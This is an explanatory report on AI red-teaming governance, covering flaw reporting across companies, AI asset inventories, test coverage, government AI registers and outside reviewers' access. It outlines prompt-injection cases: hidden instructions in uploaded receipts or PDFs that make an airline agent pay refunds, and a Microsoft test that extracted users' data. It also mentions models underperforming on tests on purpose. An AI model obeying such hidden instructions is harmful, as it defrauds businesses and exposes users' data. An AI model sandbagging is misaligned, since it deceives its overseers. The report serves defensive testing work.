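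A shared weakness may still need several repairs. The developer could train the model to ignore hidden instructions, while the airline lowers its voucher limit and the insurer requires a person to approve claims. An attack that works on one product may fail on another, so a company that hears of a flaw should test its own product before assuming it is affected.

### Getting a flaw report to everyone affected

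A person who finds a widespread flaw usually has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. Some researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass flaw reports to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's members may now share them privately, but someone who reports a flaw to OpenAI cannot know whether Google will hear about it.

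FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built, lets people send one report to many recipients. Its definition of a flaw, which draws on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, covers any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if the policy is unwritten.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system does not accept the report and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so nobody has to fill in details about attackers for a flaw that only affects honest users.

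Reporters want a short form but developers want plenty of detail, so FLARE-AI requires 6 fields and offers up to 30. The table below shows what a report of the airline's receipt attack might contain, using the main kinds of information that Longpre and colleagues discuss.

| Information | Example |
| --- | --- |
| System and access | The model's name and version, and the airline's chatbot, which the tester used through the website in Spain |
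| Description | Hidden text in an uploaded receipt makes the chatbot issue a voucher |
| Harm so far | None known, because the tester used a fictional passenger |
| Possible misuse | A fraudster could repeat the attack with new receipts |
| Steps and evidence | The receipt, the full conversation and the number of attempts that worked |
| Policy violated | The airline's rule that a passenger must have a valid claim |
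| Who is affected | The airline, the model's developer, and other companies whose chatbots read uploaded files |
| Public disclosure | The tester has told nobody else and plans to publish in 90 days |

The information in the last row helps a company decide how quickly to act, since attackers can use a published flaw immediately. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that this information is essential, but only the forms from Google and CERT, a body that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, asked for it.

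FLARE-AI produces the report in a standard format that other software can read. It uses the model's name to suggest developers, security agencies and public databases that should receive the report, and the reporter chooses which to include. Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it.

Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about confusing terms led to changes. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also say that researchers who report in good faith still need legal protection, which a better form can't provide.

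Businesses that rent a model are the hardest to reach. The person who reports the receipt attack probably doesn't know that the insurer uses the same model. The developer knows its customers and could warn them, but the insurer then has to work out which of its products contain the affected version.

### What cooperation costs

Companies that cooperate risk giving away trade secrets. A competitor with extensive access to a model could collect its answers and use them to train a rival model. The proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce that risk by banning both companies from keeping data, though each would have to trust the other to comply. Secrecy also makes the tests worse. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't run evaluations that required seeing the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

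Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also agree to delay products or limit what they offer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, had told Congress in June that companies needed clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allowed them to share. Both may be right, since sharing a jailbreak is probably lawful but a cautious lawyer may still delay it for weeks.

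Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about certain dangers, including biological threats and loss of control over AI systems. By mid-September the proposal had become part of an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

Sharing can also help attackers. A jailbreak remains dangerous until every affected company has fixed it, and each additional recipient might leak it. Longpre and colleagues worry that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves, so FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. A sensible compromise would be to give the full attack only to the developers who must reproduce it, and to warn businesses such as the airline which feature to switch off.

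Finally, several companies may come to depend on the same few testers. OpenAI and Anthropic both use METR, and at least five developers have agreements with AISI and CAISI. If METR's methods miss a certain kind of deception, its reports on both companies could be wrongly favorable, and a reader might mistake them for independent confirmation. A security failure at a shared testing firm could also expose several developers at once. More testers would reduce both problems. Microsoft's gifts to universities may help train some, but those researchers will also need access to the companies' products.

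## How does an AI asset inventory decide what gets tested?

At the hypothetical airline, the customer relations department might set up an agent that pays refunds by email while the security team arranges a test of the chatbot. No red team will attack the agent unless somebody records it. An inventory lists the systems that test planners can choose from, along with the facts they need to decide which to test first.

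### What an entry records

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its playbook describes an inventory as "an organized database of artifacts relating to an AI system or model". These can include documentation, incident response plans, links to source code, and contact details for the people responsible. With a usable inventory, staff can quickly find out when a model was last updated, how many models the organisation is running, and how many users they affect.

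Somebody planning a red-team exercise needs more detail. In early June, the entry for the airline's refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Owner | The head of customer relations, with a named engineer as second contact |
| Purpose | Reads emails sent to the refunds address, checks each claim against the fare rules and pays the valid ones |
| Model and version | A rented large language model, in the version the airline adopted on 3 March |
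| Instructions | Version 14, from 20 May |
| Data | Fare rules, booking records, and emails and attachments from anyone who writes in |
| Tools and permissions | Can read the mailbox, look up any booking and pay up to 150 euros without approval |
| Users | About 900 passengers a week, and six employees who handle exceptions |
| Risk rating | High |
| Last test | 10 February, by an outside firm that attacked the whole agent. It found two flaws, and the airline repaired both. |

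The dates show that the February test is out of date, because the airline has since changed both the model and the instructions. Testers can also use the entry to decide where to attack. The agent opens attachments from strangers and can pay out money, so a fraudster might try to get a refund by hiding instructions in a PDF.

The owner should be a person, because somebody has to approve the test, supply a safe copy of the agent and arrange repairs. If an entry names only "IT", the testers may lose their first few days. NIST also advises organisations to make a specific person or team responsible for the inventory itself.

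The airline should record the exact version of the rented model and, if the developer allows it, keep using that version until somebody has tested the next one. It should also record how long each test lasted and what it covered, because "passed" could describe four weeks of attacks on the whole agent or an afternoon of sending it rude messages.

A complete inventory would be very useful to a thief because it shows which agents can move money and which flaws are still unfixed. The airline could let all staff see which assets exist and who owns them, but show each asset's permissions and test results only to those who need them.

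### Listing the parts of one system

A bill of materials lists the parts of a single product. Software companies use a "software bill of materials" to record the components in a program. An AI bill of materials also lists parts that ordinary software lacks, such as models, datasets and written instructions.

The inventory lists the refund agent, and the agent's bill of materials would list the supplier and version of each of its parts. These parts include the rented model, the instructions, the fare rules, the program that opens attachments, and the connections to the mailbox, booking database and payment service. If a researcher finds a flaw in the program that opens attachments, the airline can search all its bills of materials for that program to find which other products need a repair.

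*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw that such a list could have exposed. Microsoft's AI Red Team found that an AI video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a specially made video file to make the application's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't normally reach, an attack called server-side request forgery. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

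The flaw was of a type that security specialists already knew about, and it had nothing to do with the AI model. Comparing a current parts list with a public database of known flaws might have caught it without any attack, which would have left the red team more time to look for problems that no database contains.

An AI asset inventory can be wrong, so it helps to check its entries against the actual components. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. A company that runs a downloaded model can compare hashes to confirm that it has the version in its records. It can't do this with a model that runs on the developer's computers,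 so it has to trust the developer's version number.

A bill of materials also doesn't show how the parts interact, so it wouldn't reveal whether hidden instructions in a PDF could trigger a payment.

### Why the whole product has to be in scope

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 red-teaming operations, which covered over 100 products by October 2024. Microsoft's own staff ran the operations, but the lessons about scope apply equally to outside teams. Some of the products were standalone models, and others were assistants, plugins and other applications with models built in.

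Testing only the model misses flaws elsewhere in a product, such as the airline chatbot's outdated fare rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that it can also raise false alarms, because an attack that works on the model may fail against the finished product, for instance when a filter blocks it.

In one Microsoft operation, testers wrote prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then used prompt injection to make the application write a script that ran those functions and extracted users' private data. The testers could not have carried out this attack on the model alone, because it would not have included the internal functions or the users' data.

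Sometimes the weakness is entirely outside the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite research by Weiss and others on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which sent their answers over encrypted connections. An eavesdropper could still see the length of each piece of text and use those lengths to reconstruct the answers. The fix had to change how the products transmitted data, so retraining the model would not have helped.

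The same model can also be much more dangerous in one product than in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patients' medical records. A company that tests the shared model once and marks both products as tested has learned little about the medical tool. An inventory therefore needs an entry for each model and a separate entry for each use of it, listing that use's purpose and users.

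The red team uses this information to plan. It starts with the harm a product could cause and works backwards to the ways somebody might bring it about. It also considers what the model can do, because testing a small model with instructions in Base64 would probably waste time if the model can't read Base64.

The team also plays ordinary users. In one test of an image generator, it wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the genders in the pictures by hand to look for stereotypes. In other tests, the team posed as distressed users of a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one.

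Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their own examples and don't report how many flaws a model-only test would have missed. The examples show that such a test can miss serious flaws, but not how common those flaws are. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks and the product teams have to develop the fixes, which is another reason to record who owns each product.

### From discovery to retesting

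#### Finding and registering assets

The airline can look for AI in at least four places, and each reveals different things.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Calls to AI models in software that the airline wrote | Tools that the airline bought |
| Cloud accounts | Models and agents that the airline pays a cloud company to run | Services that a department bought elsewhere |
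| Purchases | Subscriptions, invoices and employees' expense claims | Free tools, and AI features that a supplier adds to software the airline already has |
| Network traffic | Connections from office computers to AI services | Use on private phones, and what the employee was using the service for |

An organization can also go through its activities and ask where each one uses AI. In 2026, for example, US bank examiners began asking banks to map out how they use AI in higher-risk work such as lending and checking customers' identities, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Employees who may not think of a fraud filter as an AI asset can still explain how the bank decides which payments to stop.

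Once the airline finds an asset, someone has to complete its inventory entry and accept responsibility for it. Busy departments will put this off unless they need the entry for something else, so the airline could, for example, refuse to connect an agent to its payment service until the entry is complete. It should also avoid punishing employees who report a tool late, because others would then hide theirs.

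#### Ranking the risks

Few companies can test everything thoroughly, so they need to rank the assets in their inventory. NIST's playbook describes a common method, which multiplies the severity of a failure by its likelihood. The likelihood is usually a guess for a new agent, so it may be easier to start with what the agent can do.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework of this kind for its examiners in November 2026. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), an article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists factors that examiners may consider, including whether anyone can reverse the system's actions, how much it does without a person, what its permissions allow and how sensitive its data is. A simple agent that can start payments might therefore pose more risk than an advanced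 model that only helps staff write drafts.

The OCC's framework has four illustrative tiers. According to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), the lowest is for uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The highest is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. The airline isn't a bank, but its refund agent would belong near the top of this scale. The 150-euro limit reduces the harm from one bad payment, but a fraudster could send hundreds of emails.

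An asset's owner usually supplies the facts for its rating and may prefer a low rating because it means less work. Someone outside the owner's department should at least check the asset's permissions, since they are easy to verify and greatly affect the risk.

#### Choosing who tests what

Suppose the airline can pay for six outside tests a year. It should probably reserve most of them for the highest-ranked assets, where a missed flaw would do the most damage and passengers have the most reason to want an independent opinion. Its own staff can test an internal drafting tool in an afternoon.

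Rank shouldn't be the only factor, however. A chatbot that gives advice about passenger rights may need testing by an outside lawyer even if it can't issue vouchers. Testing one or two randomly chosen low-ranked assets each year would also be sensible. If testers find that a "low-risk" tool can open passengers' records, the airline will know it can't rely on its ratings.

#### Testing again after a change

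ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and to run new security tests. It doesn't define "major", so each company has to decide for itself. Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, similarly expects each institution to set its own criteria for when a model that keeps learning has materially changed (*Guideline E-23*).

The airline might adopt these rules for the refund agent:

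| Change | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody corrects the spelling in the instructions | Rerun the regression tests |
| The developer supplies a new version of the model | Rerun the regression tests and hold an internal red-team session |
| The airline raises the payment limit from 150 to 1,000 euros | Rate the risk again and arrange a new outside test |
| Travel agencies begin using the agent to claim refunds for groups | Rate the risk again and test the new kind of claim |

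Small changes can add up, so the airline should also set a date by which it will retest the agent regardless of what has changed. ETSI recommends logging changes to instructions and other settings that affect how a system works. If the airline connects this log to its inventory, the inventory can automatically mark the last test as out of date when the instructions change.

The airline may not notice changes that its suppliers make. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC recognises this problem. A single validation may not be enough when a third party can change how a system behaves. ETSI suggests that developers offer customers interfaces with version numbers and previews of new models. The airline could then attack a new model before any passenger uses it.

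### What standards and supervisors ask for

Several standards call for an AI asset inventory, and some also call for independent testing. The standards generally describe these as separate tasks, so a company could do both and still test the wrong products.

Govern 1.6 of NIST's framework specifies that "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems" and that organisations fund them according to their risk priorities. NIST's playbook favours listing all models and systems, or at least the high-risk ones, and warns that a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. Its guidance on Govern 1.6 doesn't mention independent testing. NIST released the framework in January 2023, is now revising it, and will update the playbook afterwards.

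ETSI's standard is stricter. Developers, those who deploy AI and those who control its data "shall maintain a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how the assets connect. In a separate principle, developers and deployers "should use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". In ETSI's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company must keep an inventory to follow the standard but does not have to use independent testers.

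This version dates from December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It builds partly on the British government's voluntary code of practice for AI security, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST has matched Govern 1.6 to four sections of the standard's final draft, which cover data, tools, computing systems and people. The section titles refer to "resources" and don't mention inventories or testing. A company that documents all four will have much of the information it needs, but must still sort it by product before a red team can use it. An outside body can certify that a company follows the standard, but the certification audit covers how the company manages AI, and auditors don't have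 to attack its AI systems.

#### Model inventories at banks

Banks kept inventories of their models long before chatbots, because an error in a model that predicts loan losses can be very expensive. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the current American guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It describes an inventory as "a comprehensive set of information for models under development or in use". It also describes keeping an inventory as common practice, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

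The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts who have enough independence and influence to get a model changed. These experts can be the bank's own employees. "Internal or outside parties" may validate a model that the bank buys from a vendor.

More importantly for red teaming, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It wouldn't cover a bank's version of the refund agent, though it could cover an older statistical model that predicts refund claims. KPMG, a consultancy, has pointed out that the narrower definition of a model allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", meaning banks can take many items off their lists. A bank that planned its red teaming from the shorter list could miss its riskiest agents. The guidance still expects banks to choose suitable controls for tools it doesn't cover.

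The OCC's framework from November covers generative and agentic AI, but it is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. Under the framework, higher-risk uses may call for more rigorous tests. The OCC withdrew an older handbook on model risk in April, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), but NIST's playbook still recommends that handbook's section on model inventories.

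Canada has chosen a broader definition. According to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, Guideline E-23 will apply to every type of model, including advanced AI, from May 2027. Institutions must record all their models in an inventory and give each a risk rating, according to the law firm Blakes' summary, *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. A Canadian bank would therefore have to list the refund agent that an American bank could leave out of its model inventory.

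### Calculating test coverage

Test coverage is the share of deployed AI assets whose current version has been tested. Suppose the airline uses 120 AI assets, counting each product or agent once and not counting its parts, which the bill of materials lists. The inventory lists 90 of these assets, and testers have examined 60 of those. But 15 of the 60 have changed since, so only 45 have been tested in their current version. Nobody has tested the 30 unlisted assets.

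| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported coverage, which counts any past test of a listed asset | 60 / 90 | 67% |
| Current-version coverage of the list | 45 / 90 | 50% |
| True coverage | 45 / 120 | 37.5% |

A manager could honestly tell the board that the airline has tested two-thirds of its listed AI, even though nearly two-thirds of the AI in use has no current test.

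Reported coverage also gives the manager a reason not to look for more AI. If her team finds and registers the 30 missing assets, reported coverage falls from 67% to 50% (60 / 120), so the airline looks worse even though it knows more about its AI. The board could avoid this by asking how many assets the team discovered since the last report and treating a high number as good work.

The airline could raise true coverage to 50% by retesting the 15 assets that have changed or by testing 15 of the unlisted ones. Retesting probably takes less work, since regression tests may already exist. But if the changes were minor and the unlisted assets include the refund agent, the airline should test the refund agent first.

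Coverage also falls if the airline does nothing. If a tenth of the assets with current tests change each month, the 45 current tests will shrink to about 24 in six months, and true coverage will fall to 20%. The airline would need four or five retests a month to stay at 37.5%. A single large testing campaign therefore has less lasting value than it first appears to.

A single coverage percentage also doesn't show which assets the airline tested. Suppose 20 of the 120 assets can move money or open passengers' records. If the airline had tested those first, all 20 would be among the 45 with current tests, but a random choice of 45 would include only seven or eight of them on average. True coverage would be 37.5% either way, so the airline should report coverage of its high-risk assets separately. It should also count only tests of the whole product. Otherwise, a quick check of one rented model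 could make a dozen products that use it appear tested.

The airline can calculate the first two figures from its inventory, but for true coverage it has to estimate how many assets the inventory leaves out. It could compare two separate searches, using the same overlap method that estimates undiscovered flaws. If a code search finds 60 assets, a network traffic search finds 50, and 25 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 25 = 120. But a tool the airline bought may create traffic without appearing in its code, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out any chatbot that employees use only on their own phones, since neither search finds it.

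## How complete are AI inventories in practice?

The hypothetical airline's inventory left out 30 of its 120 AI assets. To measure this gap in a real organisation, someone would have to search independently for its AI assets and compare the results with its inventory. Companies have little reason to publish such a comparison, so the best public evidence comes from governments, whose auditors publish their findings.

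Governments publish AI registers so that citizens can see which systems are in use and question them, and keep internal inventories so that staff know which systems they have to manage and test. According to a parliamentary document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications website, Dutch ministries first inventory all their algorithms and AI systems and then decide which belong in the public register. A system can therefore be missing from the register but still be in the internal inventory.

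### US federal agencies

US agencies have to compile an inventory of their AI uses every year and publish most of it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked these inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of the 23 civilian agencies covered, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, of which only about 200 were in operation.

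GAO compared the entries with the information federal guidance required. Five agencies had supplied all of it, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. For example, some didn't give a use's stage of development, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

An agency could fall into the group of 15 because of a few blank fields, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all entries were wrong. It also gives little information about missing systems, because an auditor who checks entries for blanks will not notice a system that has no entry.

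The agencies were slow to make corrections. GAO recommended that all 15 update their inventories, and its 2024 follow-up notes still listed all of those recommendations as open. The Department of Homeland Security had submitted a new inventory, but GAO found that it still had gaps. The Department of Transportation had prepared its update using the previous year's instructions.

GAO found an unreported AI system at the Small Business Administration (SBA). GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) reports that the SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. But SBA officials believed they had no AI uses to report from 2021 to 2023, because they had not asked anyone outside the office of the chief information officer.

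The SBA introduced an agency-wide form in 2024 and compiled an internal list of 21 uses, but it published nothing that year. Officials couldn't tell GAO why. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the decisions.

The SBA published its first inventory in March 2026, after missing a deadline in late January, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The inventory gave seven uses operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that all seven were still in early development and had no end users. A red team that planned its work from the SBA's lists would have missed the fraud tool while it was in use, and might later have set aside time for seven tools that weren't ready.

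This is only one agency, and GAO examined it because of its role in small business contracting, so the case can't show how often other agencies miss a system.

#### The latest federal inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects the inventories, published the 2025 results on 14 April 2026. They list 3,611 AI uses, and agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

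Even the rate of growth is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% from the 1,757 uses reported for 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives 69%. The two probably use different totals for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* puts that year's total at 2,133, and the 2025 total of 3,611 is 69% higher. Some of the growth may come from better reporting rather than new AI.

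The Brookings think tank notes that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. The lists also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the second Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative. Some agencies don't give each use a unique identifier, which would be a serious problem for testers. If last year's list has a "document assistant" and this year's has a "document summariser", a test planner can't tell whether last year's test covered the same tool.

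### Public registers in other countries

#### The Netherlands

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations for an inventory of their AI systems and interviewed 11 of them in depth (Netherlands Court of Audit presentation, 2024). The organisations reported 433 systems they were using or had used. Only 5% of these were in the public Algorithm Register, according to the court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024).

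DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) points out that not every system has to be in the register, so the 95% that weren't listed were not necessarily all omissions. Most of the 433 systems also weren't in regular use. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, counts 120 systems in use, 167 experiments, 141 systems that organisations had stopped using and 5 of unknown status. Even if all of the roughly 22 registered systems (5% of 433) were in use, the register would have listed fewer than one in five of the 120 systems in use.

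The organisations had told the auditors about the unlisted systems, so the 5% figure measures the share of known systems that they had published. They may still have overlooked some systems. The auditors' count also excluded military and intelligence systems and employees' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems, risks often unclear* (2024).

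The organisations also lacked basic information about the systems they did report. For 54% of the systems, they could not show that anyone had weighed the risks: 28% had no risk assessment, and for 26% it was unknown whether one existed. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, because the EU's AI Act will impose extra conditions on high-risk systems. If an inventory relied on those ratings, testers could focus on the wrong systems even if every system was listed.

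The ministries later agreed to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025. Progress elsewhere was slower when the Dutch data protection authority issued an undated statement, which Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reproduces. More than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered no algorithms, though some may have had none that belonged in the register.

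#### The United Kingdom

British public bodies describe their algorithmic tools in a standard format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publish the records online. Parliament's Committee of Public Accounts found only 33 records in January 2025. Its report, *Use of AI in Government* (2025), cites an earlier National Audit Office survey in which 37% of 87 government bodies, or about 32, said they had deployed AI. One body can use many tools, so the 33 records may have left many out. The committee criticised the lack of transparency, and the responsible department agreed that there should be more records.

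The total rose to 59 by May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and to 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The second article also reports that the government kept a promise to publish, by the end of 2025, records for all the relevant tools it had identified in its departments by March 2025. That is progress, but a department could keep the promise without looking for tools it had missed. The promise also excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and the article cites no independent check.

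Nobody can calculate what share of the government's AI the 125 records represent. In February 2026, the technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in operation (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*).

#### Australia

Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish general statements about their use of AI. Researchers led from the University of Sydney found no statements for 30 bodies that might fall under the policy, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The agency in charge of the policy considers those 30 exempt. The researchers and the agency would have to agree on who must publish a statement before anyone could measure how complete the statements are.

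### Which findings matter for testing?

These audits mostly assess whether governments tell the public enough. Some of their findings apply equally to an inventory that a company uses to plan red teaming, but others hardly apply.

| Finding | Relevance to an internal inventory |
| --- | --- |
| The Dutch register listed 5% of the systems that organisations reported | Low, because the organisations already knew about the rest |
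| The SBA missed its fraud tool after asking only one office | High, because a test planner who asked the same office would also have missed it |
| Fifteen US inventories had gaps or errors | Moderate, because the agencies may have kept better records for their own use, but confusion about what counts as AI affects any list |
| Dutch organisations couldn't demonstrate a risk assessment for 54% of their systems | High, because testers need risk information to decide what to attack first |
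| The UK had published 125 records | Low, because the standard is mandatory only for tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public |

Clark (2025), then a technology minister, explained in *Public Sector* that the British standard may not require a record for a tool that only government employees use and that has no significant influence on public decisions. If such a tool can open personnel files, it should still be near the top of a red team's list.

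Companies may have better or worse inventories than governments. A bank that has kept a model inventory for years already has people to maintain it, while a small software firm may have nobody. Surveys of unregistered AI in companies need careful reading, particularly when the sponsor sells software for finding such AI and so benefits from an alarming result. These surveys also tend to count employees rather than AI assets. If 60% of the airline's staff admit to using an unapproved chatbot, they could all be using the same one or 50 different ones.

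### Why inventories have gaps

#### Unclear definitions

People can't list their AI consistently if they disagree about what counts as AI. *Netherlands* (2026), a legal study of automated government decisions, explains that Dutch law doesn't define such decisions, while many policy documents contain their own definitions. One set of guidelines describes an algorithm as a formula or model that a computer executes to, for example, solve a problem or answer a question. Under that definition, a spreadsheet that calculates refunds would count. In 2021, officials told the Dutch auditors, the Algemene Rekenkamer, that they needed clear and consistent definitions.

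A broad definition of AI makes the inventory so long that the risky systems are hard to find, while a narrow one lets departments leave systems out. For testing, it probably helps to ask departments which of their tools can read customers' emails or pay out money, whether or not those tools are called AI.

#### AI inside other software

Suppliers often add AI to products that an organisation already uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for every use of AI in off-the-shelf products, so agencies report these uses in consolidated form. Consolidated reporting is reasonable for a public list, but testers need more detail, because one entry for "AI in office software" could cover both a grammar checker and an assistant that can search every employee's mailbox.

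Controls on spending can also miss these features. In Britain, a team that requests money for a tool covered by the transparency standard must promise to publish a record of the tool before receiving the funds. But a supplier can add an AI feature in a routine update without anyone requesting money.

#### Public tools used by staff

If an airline employee pastes a passenger's complaint into a free chatbot and asks for a polite reply, neither purchase records nor code searches will show it. The airline can't fix another company's chatbot, but once it knows about the practice, it can test whether its own controls stop staff from pasting in passport numbers.

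#### Short-lived agents

An employee could set up an agent on Monday to clear a backlog of refund claims and delete the agent on Friday. If the airline updates its inventory every 30 days, there is only about a one in six chance that an update happens during those five days. With yearly updates, the chance is about one in 73.

Updating the inventory more often would help, but it may be more practical to register the software that creates the agents, along with the broadest permissions it can give them. A red team can then test an agent with those permissions even if the agent that handled last week's claims no longer exists.

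#### Updates by hand

The number of AI systems can grow faster than staff update the inventory, even when the systems are long-lived. At 11 agencies with inventories, reported AI uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. Just before the 2024 update, the 2023 inventories could have covered at most 51% of the uses reported in 2024, and at most 11% of the generative ones.

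An inventory that depends on one employee will also deteriorate when that person leaves, as the SBA's did. Writing down the procedure and making sure a second person knows how to follow it would take little effort and reduce this risk.

### Do better inventories lead to better testing?

None of these audits measured whether a more complete inventory leads testers to find more flaws or reduces incidents. The British government evaluated its transparency records in March 2026, but according to its roadmap page, the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, the evaluation was about how well the records increase public understanding and trust. A red team can't attack a system its planners don't know about, but that doesn't show whether an organisation would find more flaws by spending another month on its inventory or on testing the systems it has already listed.

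Comparing organisations wouldn't settle the question. One with a good inventory can recognise more of its incidents as involving AI, so it may report more than a careless organisation does. It may also have better engineers and a larger testing budget, which would reduce incidents regardless of its inventory. A fairer study would choose some departments at random to search for unlisted AI before their next red-team exercise, give every department the same testing budget, and compare the number of serious flaws the testers found.

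## How independent are external reviewers, and what can they see?

An inventory can identify a system for outside testing, but the company that owns the system still decides how much of it the testers see. Testers with deep access usually depend on the company for it and accept limits on what they can publish, while testers with no ties to the company can usually test only what any customer can use.

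### Five levels of access

Reviewers' access ranges from the public product to the company's own files and staff. The levels in between are early versions of a model, versions without safeguards, and the model's internal workings. These workings include its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any reasoning it writes before answering.

| Access | A question it can help answer | A question it can't answer |
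| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | Can a passenger get the airline's chatbot to promise a refund that the airline doesn't owe? | Does the model's developer use a more dangerous model internally? |
| Early model through an interface | Is the next model better at hacking than the current one? | How will the model behave after the rest of its training? |
| Model without safeguards | How much could the model help someone make a biological weapon if nothing stopped it? | How hard is it to get past the safeguards? |
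| Internal workings | Did the model do badly on a test on purpose? | Did managers know about a problem and launch anyway? |
| Documents and staff | Did the company follow its own rules when it approved the launch? | Will the model fail in a way that nobody at the company has seen? |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives examples of the middle levels. For GPT-5, a panel of specialists used a version that answers any request, however harmful. They worked through their own biological scenarios and scored how much the answers would help a novice. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, because signs of deliberate underperformance may appear only there.

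Outside reviewers sometimes assess documents because they can't run the experiments themselves. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them for harmful tasks to estimate what a malicious person could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure for this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training in response and explained why it didn't adopt the other recommendations. This kind of review can catch a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers have to trust the company's data.

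The airline can give testers access to its instructions, logs and staff, but only the developer can let them examine the rented model's internals.

### How much access do reviewers get?

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, as Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026. Developers that allow more access negotiate each contract individually, and the public rarely sees the terms. These developers can also substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

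Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, reviewers rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best reviews in early 2026 reached only the lowest level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if companies took its advice, though people who have negotiated contracts for such work are also well placed to describe them.

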